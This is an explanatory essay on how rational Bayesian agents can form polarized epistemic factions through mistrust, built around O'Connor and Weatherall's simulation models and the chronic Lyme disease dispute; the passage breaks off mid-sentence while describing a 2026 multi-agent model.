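# Can epistemic factions form among rational agents without bias, motivated reasoning or social pressure?

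## Factions, polarization and the expectation that rational agents will agree

An epistemic faction is a group of people who share beliefs about several factual questions and differ from other groups on those questions. A common explanation for factions is that their members already had something in common, such as a political ideology or personality type. Some philosophers of science have asked whether factions would also form among people who had nothing like this in common and only wanted to find out what is true.

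In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) ask why Americans who dismiss climate science also tend to believe that widespread gun ownership poses relatively few risks. A libertarian ideology might explain that pair, since both beliefs count against government restrictions. But the same people tend to think that legal marijuana would pose an unacceptable risk to society, which one would not expect of a libertarian, and that poor Black Americans just need to work harder to reach economic equality with whites. It is hard to name a coherent idea from which all four beliefs follow. Weatherall and O'Connor cite survey research for the link between climate and guns, but they infer the wider pattern from voting behavior and from the correlation between party and views on settled science, so the evidence is firmer for some of these pairs than for others.

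Their answer, published in *Synthese* in 2021, is a computer simulation in which honest agents gather evidence about the world, share everything they find, and still form factions. This is surprising because such agents ought to end up agreeing.

### Polarization, factions and alignment

Polarization here means that subgroups of a population hold stable, opposing beliefs on a question even though they discuss it and share evidence. A disagreement that is soon resolved does not count. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) gives the example of chronic Lyme disease, over which two camps of physicians have disagreed for decades, though both want to help the same patients and can read the same studies.

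Factionalization is the process by which beliefs on two or more questions both polarize and become correlated across a population. The example below uses invented credences for four people on two claims, that human activity is warming the climate and that widespread gun ownership makes a society more dangerous. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

| Person | No factions: climate | No factions: guns | Two factions: climate | Two factions: guns |
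|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | .95 | .95 | .95 | .95 |
| Bill | .95 | .05 | .95 | .95 |
| Carla | .05 | .95 | .05 | .05 |
| Dev | .05 | .05 | .05 | .05 |

In every column, two people are nearly sure of the claim and two nearly rule it out. Both populations have therefore polarized on both questions, and a pollster who asked about one claim at a time could not tell them apart. The difference is in the rows, where a person's view on climate fully predicts their view on guns in the second population but doesn't predict it at all in the first. Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, describes factionalization in much the same way, using the example of vaccines and climate change. Once beliefs have factionalized, learning that someone doubts one is some evidence that they doubt the other. Which beliefs go together doesn't matter. If Ann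 and Bill had been sure of the climate claim and nearly ruled out the one about guns, and Carla and Dev had done the reverse, there would still be two factions.

Sociologists and political scientists study a related phenomenon called issue alignment, or constraint, the degree to which people's positions on different issues correlate. The political scientist Philip Converse did the first such studies in the 1960s and found very weak correlations in the general public, as the researcher Austin Kozlowski recounted in an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. Alignment is a broader notion than epistemic factions because it includes values and policy preferences, where there may be no fact to discover, and it can exist to some degree among people who hold only mild opinions.

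The word "polarization" has several meanings that are easily confused. Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, calls it the name for a large cluster of different concepts. Psychologists and philosophers speak of *belief polarization* when two people react to the same evidence by moving in opposite directions. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues showed people conflicting studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, and those who had disagreed at the outset came away disagreeing more. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, take this as their classic case. Belief polarization is one step in a process, whereas polarization in the population sense is a lasting state that can arise without that step. Two people can end up stably opposed without ever having moved in opposite directions, if one of them follows the evidence and the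 other stops responding to it.

*Group polarization* is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme by talking to one another. It can happen without an opposing side, as when jurors who all lean toward guilt become certain of it by deliberating.

### How an ideal agent revises a belief

The standard of rationality in most of this literature is Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian has coherent credences, which is to say that they obey the laws of probability, and always revises them by Bayes' rule. If H is a hypothesis and E is some new evidence, the rule sets the new credence in H at

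P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence came in (the prior), and P(H|E) is the credence afterwards (the posterior). P(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E|not-H) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. P(E) is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by the prior credences that the hypothesis is true and that it is false. Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. A credence of .6 is the same as odds of .6 to .4, or 1.5, and the new odds equal the old odds times the *likelihood ratio*, P(E|H) / P(E|not-H). This ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors the hypothesis over its denial, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither.

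Suppose a new drug cures either 60 percent of patients or 40 percent, and six of the ten patients a doctor treats with it recover. This result favors the 60 percent rate by a likelihood ratio of (.6/.4)^6 × (.4/.6)^4, or 2.25. A colleague who began with a credence of .3 in the 60 percent rate moves from odds of about .43 to .96, which is a credence of .49. Another who began at .6 moves from odds of 1.5 to about 3.4, a credence of .77. They are still nearly as far apart as before, but if four more batches of ten turn out the same way, the first colleague will be at .96 and the second at .99.

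Both colleagues had to move in the same direction because they agreed about how probable the result was under each hypothesis. The disagreement in their priors remains, since the second colleague's odds are still 3.5 times the first's. It no longer matters because both colleagues' odds are now so high that their credences are close to 1.

### Two theorems about agreement

Nielsen and Stewart call the expectation that rational people who learn the same evidence will resolve their disagreements the "optimistic thesis about learning". They suggest that something like it underlies much ordinary practice, from mediation to activism, but they think it is false. Two famous results nonetheless lend it support. As QuantEcon's lecture notes *Merging of Opinions* point out, one concerns people with the same prior and different information, and the other concerns people with different priors and the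 same information.

The first is game theorist Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Two people have *common knowledge* of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and have not shared it with each other.

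The argument starts from the set of all situations compatible with what the two people have in common knowledge. The first person's private information may vary across these situations, but her credence must be the same in all of them because it is common knowledge. Her credence therefore equals its average over the set, which is the probability the shared prior gives to the event given that set. The same is true of the second person, so their credences must be equal. A paper by Cowen and Hanson, excerpted by Econlib, describes another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows." Someone who shares your prior and still disagrees with you must have seen something you have not, which you should take into account.

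These are strong assumptions. Real people seldom have common knowledge of one another's exact credences, and there is no obvious reason for them all to have started from the same prior.

The second result does not assume a common prior. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who start from different priors and then watch the same stream of evidence indefinitely. Their theorem requires that neither person rule out anything the other thinks possible. This condition is called (mutual) absolute continuity, and Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe it as agreement on what events are possible. If it holds, each person is certain (assigns probability 1) that their opinions about everything still to come will get arbitrarily close. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell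 to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the result: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

QuantEcon gives an example in which a skeptic and an optimist forecast the tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. At the start, the skeptic gives heads a chance of about .11 on the next toss and the optimist about .89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next one differ by about .01. Strictly, a related theorem guarantees this result when the coin's bias is fixed. Their full distributions of belief about the bias are still .23 apart, on a scale where 0 is complete agreement and 1 is none.

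So the theorem puts no limit on how long agreement may take. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require its main condition, absolute continuity, which they say assumes a great deal of agreement from the start. The evidence also has to keep coming until it settles every question at issue. In the coin example it does, because the tosses arrive whatever anyone believes. But scientists have to gather their evidence, and what they investigate depends on what they already think.

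### The bandit model with full trust

The economists Bala and Goyal modeled this dependence in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998). In their model, people choose repeatedly between actions with unknown payoffs, and learn from their own results and their neighbors'. Bala and Goyal proved that in a connected society everyone does equally well in the long run, so if the actions differ in payoff, everyone ends up choosing the same one. The philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted the model to scientific communities in 2007, and Weatherall and O'Connor built on his version.

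The agents face what statisticians call a two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine, in which they must work out which of two arms pays out more. Action A is familiar, and everyone knows that it succeeds half the time. Action B is new, and nobody knows whether it succeeds with probability .5 + e or .5 − e, where e is a small number. In fact B is better. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, motivates the set-up with clinicians who have long prescribed one drug and now hear of a rival whose success rate is unknown.

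Each agent begins with a random credence that B is better. In every round, agents whose credence is above .5 try B a fixed number of times, n, and the rest try A. Everyone then shares their results and updates on all of them by Bayes' rule. Trying A provides no evidence about B, since A's success rate is the same whichever hypothesis about B is true. A report of k successes in n trials of B has a likelihood ratio of ((.5 + e)/(.5 − e))^(2k − n), which for a given e depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. Setting e to .1 gives the earlier drug example.

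Under these rules the group always reaches consensus. Everyone hears the same reports and trusts them fully, so each report multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. A skeptic's beliefs therefore keep changing as long as others test B. Good results raise the confidence of skeptics and enthusiasts alike, and because B really is better, results tend to be good. Usually all agents end up nearly certain that B is better.

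The agents can also all abandon B even though it is better. With e at .1 and ten trials, B yields fewer than five successes about one time in six, and a run of bad luck early on can be enough to make everyone give up on it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example with four medical researchers whose credences that a new treatment is better are .33, .49, .51 and .66. Only the last two test it. The treatment is in fact better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, one with a probability of .4 if the treatment is better and .6 if it is worse. After they share these results, the four credences are .18, .30, .32 and .46. Nobody now favors the new treatment, so nobody tests it, and the researchers never get the evidence that could correct their mistake. The chance of this is .4 × .4, or 16 percent. If the most confident researcher had not heard the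 other's result, her credence would have been about .56 and she would have tested the treatment again.

Each agent has updated on the evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires, yet the group has permanently abandoned the better treatment. The agents do always take the action that currently looks best, and never try B just to learn about it, as a more farsighted experimenter might. In this model, individually rational agents come to agree, but not necessarily on the truth. They may also agree only on what to do. The four researchers' credences still range from .18 to .46, and will stay where they are because no new evidence is coming in. A false consensus of this kind is permanent, whereas a long enough run of bad results could in principle undo a true one, though Weatherall and O'Connor note that the probability of this goes to zero as the agents' credences approach 1.

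How often the group goes wrong depends on the model's settings, and partly on who hears from whom. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone saw everyone's results learned faster but ended in error more often than groups with fewer connections, for the reason shown in the example of the four researchers. The group converged in all 10,000 runs for each network.

Weatherall and O'Connor keep every agent connected to every other, so that no lasting division in their simulations can come from some agents having missed the evidence. They also keep the bandit problem and the honest reports, but they drop the assumption of full trust, and without it consensus is no longer assured.

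## The trust rule: giving less weight to evidence from people who disagree

O'Connor and Weatherall had the dispute over chronic Lyme disease in mind when they dropped the assumption of full trust. Physicians in that dispute seemed to have stopped trusting one another's evidence.

### The dispute over chronic Lyme disease

In the mid-1970s the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified Lyme disease as a new illness among people in and around Lyme, Connecticut, who had joint pain, extreme fatigue and "brain fog". He and others traced it to tick bites, and the entomologist Willy Burgdorfer later isolated the bacterium that causes it. Many patients needed only one course of antibiotics. By the 1990s Steere was getting death threats from Lyme patients. He had come to think that doctors were using Lyme as a catchall diagnosis for people with similar symptoms, and giving some of them harmful antibiotics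 they didn't need.

Physicians known as "Lyme-literate" think that the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, and that long courses relieve the symptoms. They point to studies in which macaques still tested positive after intense treatment. Most physicians, including Steere, think that the symptoms come from damage the infection did earlier, or from other poorly understood conditions such as fibromyalgia. They cite randomized trials in which long courses of antibiotics brought no benefit. Each side discounts the other's studies. Establishment physicians tend to see the Lyme-literate as quacks, and the Lyme-literate suspect Steere and his collaborators of serving industry interests.

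The evidence would be hard to interpret even if everyone trusted it. The National Academies' *Charting a Path Toward New Treatments for Lyme Infection-Associated Chronic Illnesses* (2025) describes a Dutch study that followed 1,135 people after treatment for Lyme disease. Fatigue, pain or cognitive problems lasted at least six months in 27.2 percent of them, but also in 21.2 percent of healthy controls. A doctor therefore cannot easily tell whether Lyme disease caused a particular patient's lasting symptoms.

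O'Connor and Weatherall asked whether mistrust alone could keep a community divided when its members share the same aims.

### Models in which people share opinions

Social scientists already knew that a group can stay divided if its members listen only to people who roughly agree with them. A well-known example is the bounded-confidence model, which Hegselmann and Krause explored in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002). Each agent's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with the average of all opinions within a certain distance of it, including its own.

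Hegselmann and Krause gave 625 agents random opinions. When agents listened only to others within .01 of themselves, they ended up with 38 different opinions. At a distance of .15 they formed two camps, and at .25 they all agreed. The two camps form because agents at the extremes have neighbors on only one side, so they move inward and bunch together. These bunches then draw in agents from the middle, until the gap between the camps is wider than .15 and neither can influence the other.

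But these agents gather no evidence about the world, and their opinions are neither true nor false. Hegselmann and Krause later added a true value that pulled opinions toward it. O'Connor and Weatherall report that, in this version, all the agents eventually reached the truth if each was even slightly drawn to it. So it was unclear whether a community could stay divided if all its members were gathering evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents do gather evidence, and they share their results rather than their opinions.

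### Updating on a report that may be wrong

Bayes' rule in its usual form applies to evidence that an agent is certain of. In O'Connor and Weatherall's illustration, Ian tells Jill that he observed some evidence E, but Jill isn't sure that he did. For this they use Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for uncertain evidence that takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jill considers what she would believe about a hypothesis H if E had happened and what she would believe if it had not. She then averages the two, weighted by how likely she now thinks each is:

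new P(H) = P(H|E) × P′(E) + P(H|not-E) × P′(not-E)

Here P′(E) is her credence in E after hearing from Ian. If P′(E) is 1, she updates by Bayes' rule. If it equals P(E), her credence in E before he spoke, P(H) does not change.

Jeffrey's rule leaves open how much Jill should trust Ian. O'Connor and Weatherall let this depend on d, the distance between their credences that action B is the better one. Their reasoning is that Jill's own beliefs are her best guide to whether Ian tends to get things right, so when he disagrees with her she takes him to be less reliable. In the first version of the model, her credence in his evidence is

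P′(E) = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

The mistrust multiplier, m, sets how fast trust falls with distance. If Jill and Ian agree exactly, d is 0 and she is certain of his evidence. As their beliefs move apart, P′(E) falls in a straight line until m × d reaches 1. From there on, P′(E) equals P(E) and his report has no effect on her. If m is 2, this happens when their beliefs are .5 or more apart.

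The second version has no such limit:

P′(E) = max(0, 1 − m × d × (1 − P(E)))

When m × d is greater than 1, Jill thinks E is less likely after Ian reports it than she did before. Her belief moves away from whatever his evidence supports, which is called anti-updating.

### A simpler form of the rule

The first version is easier to understand after some algebra. Let w stand for min(1, m × d). Then P′(not-E) is w × P(not-E), and Jeffrey's rule becomes

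new P(H) = P(H|E) × (1 − w × P(not-E)) + w × P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

By the laws of probability, Jill's old credence P(H) equals P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E). The last term above is therefore w × (P(H) − P(H|E) × P(E)). Substituting this and collecting the terms in P(H|E) gives

new credence = (1 − w) × (credence after full trust) + w × (old credence)

The formula no longer includes the prior probability of the evidence. Jill calculates the credence she would have if she trusted Ian completely, then moves only part of the way toward it. If w is .6, she moves 40 percent of the way. The discount depends only on how far apart their beliefs are, so she applies it equally to favorable and unfavorable evidence about B.

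O'Connor and Weatherall give an example with two agents, a believer whose credence in B is .6 and a skeptic whose credence is .3. B succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse. The believer tries B ten times and gets seven successes, which favors B by a likelihood ratio of about 5. Her credence rises to .88. If the skeptic trusted her fully, his would rise from .3 to .684. But their credences started .3 apart, so with m at 2, w is .6. His new credence is .4 × .684 + .6 × .3, or about .45.

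Both agents have moved toward the truth, but she has moved further, so the distance between them has grown from .3 to .43. That raises w from .6 to .86, so he will move only 14 percent of the way to a full update on her next report. The greater distance has reduced trust, which will make the disagreement harder to end.

A growing gap doesn't always lead to a lasting division. If the believer gets seven successes again, the skeptic rises to just over .50 and starts trying B himself. He may well come to agree with her, because agents in these models always treat their own evidence as certain, as Weatherall and O'Connor point out in their later paper. But suppose he had started at .2. The first report would have taken him only to .27, which is .61 away from the believer's .88. With m at 2, he would then ignore her, however many successes she reported, unless her credence fell below about .77.

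### When a division is permanent

Two credences are never more than 1 apart. If m is 1 or less, w is therefore always below 1 (except between agents who are completely certain of opposite things), and skeptics always adjust their credences at least slightly when they hear a report. Since B is better, the believers' reports tend to favor it and eventually persuade the skeptics, unless everyone gives up on B first. A permanent division is possible only if m is above 1, because some agents can then come to ignore others entirely.

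The value of m also determines which agents believers cannot influence. Once believers have a credence of .99, their reports have no effect on anyone whose credence is .99 − 1/m or lower.

| m | Distance at which trust runs out | Skeptics whom believers at .99 cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never, in practice | none |
| 1.1 | .91 | those at .08 or below |
| 1.5 | .67 | those at .32 or below |
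| 2 | .50 | those at .49 or below |
| 3 | .33 | all of them |

The last row includes everyone at .5 or below. When m is 3, agents slightly above .5 also ignore the believers, but they try B themselves and can learn from their own results.

Skeptics have no such opportunity, because they choose action A, whose results contain no information about B. The division therefore depends on both their mistrust and their not testing B. This fits some disputes better than the Lyme dispute, where much of the evidence that establishment physicians rely on comes from trials of the treatment they doubt. A skeptic in the model would never have run those trials.

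### What the simulations found

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents who all saw each other's results. They varied m from 0 to 3, B's success rate from .501 to .8, and the number of times an agent tried an action per round from 1 to 100. They ran each combination 1,000 times. A run ended when every agent's credence that B was better was above .99 (true consensus), when every agent's credence was below .5 (false consensus), or when the community had stably polarized. They counted a community as polarized if every agent was either above .99, or at .5 or below and too far from all the agents above .99 to be influenced by their results.

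With full trust, such communities always reach consensus. When agents discounted and eventually ignored those who disagreed with them, 50 percent of runs across all settings ended in polarization, 40 percent in true consensus and 10 percent in false consensus. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they depend on which settings are included. Their definition also counts a community of twenty as polarized if just one agent stably disagrees with the rest. Larger communities polarized slightly more often, partly because they are more likely to contain at least one such agent.

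The higher m was, the more often communities polarized and the larger the share of agents who ended up with the false belief. At high values, many agents who started out skeptical never trusted the believers enough to change their minds. At lower values, believers could persuade more of them before the gap in beliefs became too wide. Polarization was also less common when B was much better than A, because strong evidence raises credences quickly, but when trust was low enough almost every run still polarized.

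The most confident of Zollman's four medical researchers would have kept testing the better treatment if she had heard less from the others, and O'Connor and Weatherall accept that temporary disagreement can have this benefit. In their simulations, though, the average share of false beliefs still rose as mistrust (m) increased. This is partly because all the agents are competent and honest, so none of them deserves to be mistrusted. Weatherall calls this a major limitation of the models as explanations in his 2025 lecture slides, *Polarization and Factionalization*. The models show that mistrust does harm in a community of reliable people, but real communities also include some people who are unreliable or dishonest.

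Partial mistrust slows agreement even where it can't cause a permanent division. Suppose m is 1, a skeptic is at .05, and a believer at .99 reports six successes in ten. Full trust would take the skeptic to about .11, but because they are .94 apart he moves only to .053. In communities of six agents, with B succeeding 55 percent of the time, consensus took two or three times as long on average with m at 1 as with full trust. In the meantime a community can look polarized, with one group above .99 and another below .5, although it will eventually agree. An observer who saw only the credences during this period could not tell that the division was temporary.

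### Other ways for trust to fall

There is no reason to think that trust falls in a straight line, and O'Connor and Weatherall describe their two functions as arbitrary. They also tried an exponential function, P′(E) = exp(−m × d), in which trust falls steeply at first and then levels off, and a logistic one, P′(E) = 1/(1 + exp(m × (d − .5))), in which trust follows an S-shaped curve. The results were qualitatively the same, provided that at some distance P′(E) fell to P(E) or lower, where a report stops being persuasive. With the exponential function and m at 3, for example, a report to which Jill had given a one-in-five chance would lose its effect at a distance of about .54.

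If P′(E) gets ever closer to P(E) but never reaches it, skeptics always respond a little and the division isn't permanent. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried such a function, and found that agreement could take so long that the division was stable for practical purposes. Lasting division therefore depends on whether trust falls to zero, or nearly so, between people who strongly disagree, and the shape of the curve makes little difference. They did not use data about real scientists to estimate how far trust falls, and the simulations can't show whether it falls this far among them.

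### Anti-updating

In the second version of the model, skeptics treat a report from someone they deeply mistrust as a reason to believe the opposite, whereas in the first they at worst ignore it. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this to a 2016 study by Cook and Lewandowsky, in which conservatives who learned of the scientific consensus on climate change became more skeptical about it.

Suppose that Jill's credence in B is .1, Ian's is .9, and m is 2. Ian reports seven successes in ten trials, and E is that exact number of successes. With full trust Jill's credence would rise to .36, and in the first version of the model it would stay at .1. In the second version, P′(E) falls to 0, so she becomes certain that Ian did not get seven successes, and her credence in B drops to about .08. The drop is small because she already thought seven successes unlikely, so ruling them out gives her little evidence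 against B. But her credence drops again with each new report, and after ten like it from people at least as confident as Ian, it would be about .015.

A bad result from Ian would instead make Jill think better of B. But B is in fact better, so good results are more common, and the skeptics' credences tend to fall as the believers produce more evidence. Polarized communities end up with one group's credences above .99 and the other's below .01. Without anti-updating, the skeptics stop at various credences, some not far below .5, and they are better described as unpersuaded than as convinced of the opposite. The anti-updating version is therefore closer to a dispute like the one over Lyme disease, where both sides seem sure of themselves, but it requires much stronger mistrust.

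With anti-updating, communities polarized slightly more often than when agents ignored each other, and more agents tended to end up with the false belief, especially at high values of m. Some moderates would have accepted the true belief after hearing good results from other moderates, but reports from the most confident believers pushed them the other way. Anti-updating did slightly better on average in a few settings, mostly with small communities.

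### Would a neutral party help?

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that if mistrust is causing the Lyme dispute, independent researchers could review the evidence. Physicians who dismiss the other side might still listen to someone whose views are closer to their own.

The simple form of the rule shows how a neutral researcher could persuade a skeptic, and why her influence might not last. With m at 2, the skeptic who stopped at .27 ignores all the confident believers, but he gives some weight to evidence from a neutral researcher at .6. If she tries B and reports seven successes in ten, he rises to .40. But the same result moves her to .88, so he barely responds to her next report. If that one is equally good, he reaches only .42, and she is then so confident that he ignores her as well. She would do better to collect all the evidence first and present it in one large review, instead of a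 series of small studies, while he still regards her as neutral. A single report with overwhelming evidence for B would take him to about .52, and he would then start testing B himself.

The National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government, have since carried out a review of roughly this kind. According to its press release, *Research Funders Should Prioritize Finding Treatments to Ease Symptoms of Chronic Illnesses* (2025), the committee found no treatment that researchers had validated as safe and effective for people with lasting symptoms after Lyme disease. Well-designed trials had tested almost nothing but antibiotics, and the committee called for trials of other treatments. It also concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the symptoms came from Lyme disease or something else. The review is a poor test of the suggestion because the committee had no overwhelming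 evidence to present to either side.

The dispute continued in May 2026, when HHS, the US health department, announced a collaboration with the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society to help patients find clinicians through the society's directory. Jake Scott, a physician, responded in the CIDRAP op-ed *The wrong cure* that most of the patients who come to him with a diagnosis of chronic Lyme disease do not have it, and that the federal plan lends support to an often mistaken diagnosis.

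## How beliefs on unrelated questions become correlated

The physicians in O'Connor and Weatherall's model judge one another's evidence only by their views on the question in dispute. People often know one another's views on other questions too. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model of factions, agents investigate several unrelated questions and judge a source by its views on all of them. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of a vaccine skeptic who wants to know whether homeopathy works, and who may trust another vaccine skeptic over someone who thinks vaccines are safe.

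### Axelrod's model of cultural diffusion

This model's forerunner is a model of cultural diffusion that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1997. In Axelrod's model, each actor occupies a fixed site on a grid and might represent a village. A village's culture is a list of features, such as language, religion and style of dress, and each feature takes one of several possible traits. When a village meets a neighbor, the chance that it copies one of the neighbor's traits equals the proportion of features on which they already match. If they match on two features out of five, the chance is 40 percent. If one then copies the other, they match on three, and the chance rises to 60 percent the next time they meet. According to *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture*, an online analysis of the model, the process stops when every pair of neighbors either matches on every feature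 or differs on every feature.

The grid may then contain several regions, each with a uniform culture and nothing in common with the region next door. You can infer a good deal about a village's religion from its language, although nothing in the model connects the two. Weatherall and O'Connor quote Axelrod's conclusion that when traits correlate strongly across regions, "one should not assume that there is some natural way" in which they belong together.

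But no trait in Axelrod's model is truer or more useful than another, and the villages cannot check. As with the bounded-confidence models, it was unclear whether the result would hold for agents who could test their beliefs against the world.

### Trust across two questions

Weatherall and O'Connor's agents face two bandit problems of the kind described earlier, and B is the better action in both. The problems are unrelated, so results from one contain no information about the other. Each agent starts with a random credence on each problem, then tests actions and shares results as before.

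If one agent's credences on the two questions are p₁ and p₂, and another's are q₁ and q₂, the distance between them is

d = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)²]

This is the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between two points in a square. It ranges from 0, when the agents agree exactly, to √2 (about 1.41), when they are certain of opposite answers to both questions. The trust rule is otherwise the same as before. In the version without anti-updating, a listener moves a fraction 1 − min(1, m × d) of the way toward the credence that full trust would give. This fraction now applies to the source's evidence on both questions.

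Suppose m is 1.2 and Sara has a credence of .9 on both questions. Yusuf's credences are .45 on question one and .85 on question two, and Zoe's are .45 and .15, so Yusuf and Zoe agree exactly on question one. Yusuf's distance from Sara is √(.45² + .05²), or .45, so he gives her evidence 46 percent weight. Zoe's distance from Sara is √(.45² + .75²), or .87. Multiplied by 1.2, this is more than 1, so Zoe ignores Sara's evidence on both questions.

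Now suppose B succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent if it is worse, and every test of B yields six successes in ten. Sara's first report on question one raises Yusuf's credence that B is better from .45 to .54. He now favors B and will test it himself from the next round. Zoe stays at .45 and keeps choosing A, which gives her no new evidence. If Yusuf and Zoe had judged Sara only by her view on question one, her view would have been equally far from both of theirs, and Zoe would have reached .54 too.

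Zoe can still learn a little from Yusuf, who is closer to her than Sara is. The table shows what happens if all three measure their distances at the start of each round. Each cell gives the credence on question one, then question two.

| | Sara | Yusuf | Zoe | Weight Zoe gives Yusuf's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | .90, .90 | .45, .85 | .45, .15 | 16% |
| After one round | .95, .96 | .54, .95 | .45, .17 | 7% |
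| After two rounds | .98, .99 | .79, .98 | .46, .18 | none |

As Yusuf becomes more confident on both questions, he moves out of Zoe's range as well. Unless the others have a run of bad luck, she will be wrong about both questions for good, while they become nearly certain of the truth. She has lost the evidence on question one because of her view on question two, even though the questions are unrelated.

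Each extra question can increase the distance between two people's beliefs. A permanent division requires an m above 1 when there is one question, but only above 1/√2, or about .71, when there are two, because distances can then reach 1.41. Distances also grow between people who don't hold extreme views. If m is 2 and two agents have random credences, the chance that they are close enough to influence each other is 75 percent with one question, 48 percent with two and 28 percent with three. Weatherall and O'Connor accordingly found that, at a given m, communities polarized more often when agents judged sources by their beliefs on all the questions together than when they judged them separately on each question.

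### Measuring the correlation

Weatherall and O'Connor varied m, the number of agents, the number of trials per round and how much better B was, and ran the model 1,024 times at each combination of settings. When a community had stably polarized on both questions, they scored each agent 1 for a true belief and 0 for a false one on each question. They calculated the Pearson correlation, r, between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if everyone who is right about one question is right about the other, and −1 if they are all wrong about the other. Either way there are two factions, so they used the absolute value of r.

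In a small group, the absolute correlation between two beliefs will be above 0 even if they form independently. If six agents split three against three at random on each of two questions, it averages .4. For twenty agents who split ten against ten, it averages about .17. Weatherall and O'Connor therefore compared their results with a baseline in which agents faced the same two problems, but their trust in each other on each question depended only on how far apart their beliefs on that question were. A correlation is evidence of factionalization only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

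The two models are a little awkward to compare at low levels of mistrust, because agents in the baseline model can divide permanently only when m exceeds 1, while agents who combine the questions can do so when m exceeds .71. The same m therefore represents a different degree of division in each model. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest imagining the baseline curve shifted left, so that both curves begin where division becomes possible.

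### A community already split on one question

In the simplest version of the model, half the agents start out certain that B is better on question one, the other half start out certain that it is worse, and none of them ever change their minds. The agents then form beliefs about question two, starting from random credences. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to a society already divided over vaccines that begins to consider whether genetically modified crops are dangerous.

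Two agents from opposite camps are always at least 1 apart, even if they agree exactly on the new question. If m is .9, a listener gives evidence from the other camp a weight of 10 percent at most, and ignores it once their views on the new question differ by about .48. If m is 1 or more, the listener never learns from the other camp. Each camp must then discover the truth by itself, and may fail. In a community of six split into two camps of three, there is a one in eight chance that all the members of a given camp start with credences below .5 on the new question. None of them will test B, and they will ignore the results of anyone in the other camp who does. If the other camp finds out that B is better, the community will be split on the new question along the same lines as on the old one.

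At every setting, beliefs in communities that polarized were more strongly correlated than in the baseline. Polarization on the new question became more likely as m increased, and was always more likely with anti-updating.

Although mistrust produces the correlation, the correlation began to fall when m rose above 1. Members of the same camp agree completely on question one, so their beliefs differ only on question two, by at most 1. As long as m is no more than 1, those who have learned the truth can always influence skeptics in their own camp, and the camp cannot stay divided. With a higher m, a camp can stay divided on question two, as in the single-question model, and the community may break into four camps, one for each combination of answers.

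Weatherall and O'Connor regard these as four epistemic factions, because the members of each share a bundle of beliefs and distrust everyone with a different bundle. They think the correlation coefficient is a less effective measure in such cases. But if the four camps were of equal size, the correlation would be zero, as it is for Ann, Bill, Carla and Dev in the population without factions. Very high mistrust therefore produces more polarization but less of the correlation between beliefs, such as those about climate and guns, that the model was meant to explain.

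Mintz, Simonson and colleagues (2026), in *When minor issues matter*, found a similar progression in a model of opinions without evidence. The simulated people hold yes-or-no opinions on several issues. Someone who discusses an issue with a sufficiently similar person adopts that person's opinion, and otherwise adopts the opposite one. When the required similarity was low, the population usually reached consensus. At higher levels it often split into two camps that disagreed about everything. At the highest levels every combination of opinions persisted for a very long time, each held by roughly the same number of people.

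Mintz and colleagues also let some issues count more than others in judging similarity. They found more polarization when a few issues had most of the weight, and more diversity of opinion when the weight was spread widely. Weatherall and O'Connor's distance measure gives every question equal weight. Modeling someone who cares much more about a stranger's view of vaccines than of homeopathy would require a different formula, which might change the level of mistrust at which two camps become four.

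### When the fixed belief stands for a social identity

Nobody in the divided community ever changes their mind about question one, so the 1s and 0s that represent those beliefs could equally represent a social identity, such as political party or race, as Weatherall and O'Connor point out. The model then describes two groups that mistrust each other's evidence and come to hold opposite beliefs about something unrelated to their identities.

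The belief each group ends up with varies from one run of the model to the next. Group identity therefore explains why members agree with each other, but not why they hold a particular belief rather than its opposite. In a common cause explanation, by contrast, a conservative's values, for example, would lead them to doubt climate science in particular.

Other models suggest that mistrust between groups doesn't always have this effect. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents who exchange yes-or-no opinions on a set of issues and learn whom to trust. Their learning rule comes from Bayesian inference about a source that may be unreliable. Agreement increases trust, and agents move away from the opinions of those they distrust, much like anti-updating. Each agent also has one of two labels, which contain no information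 about the issues.

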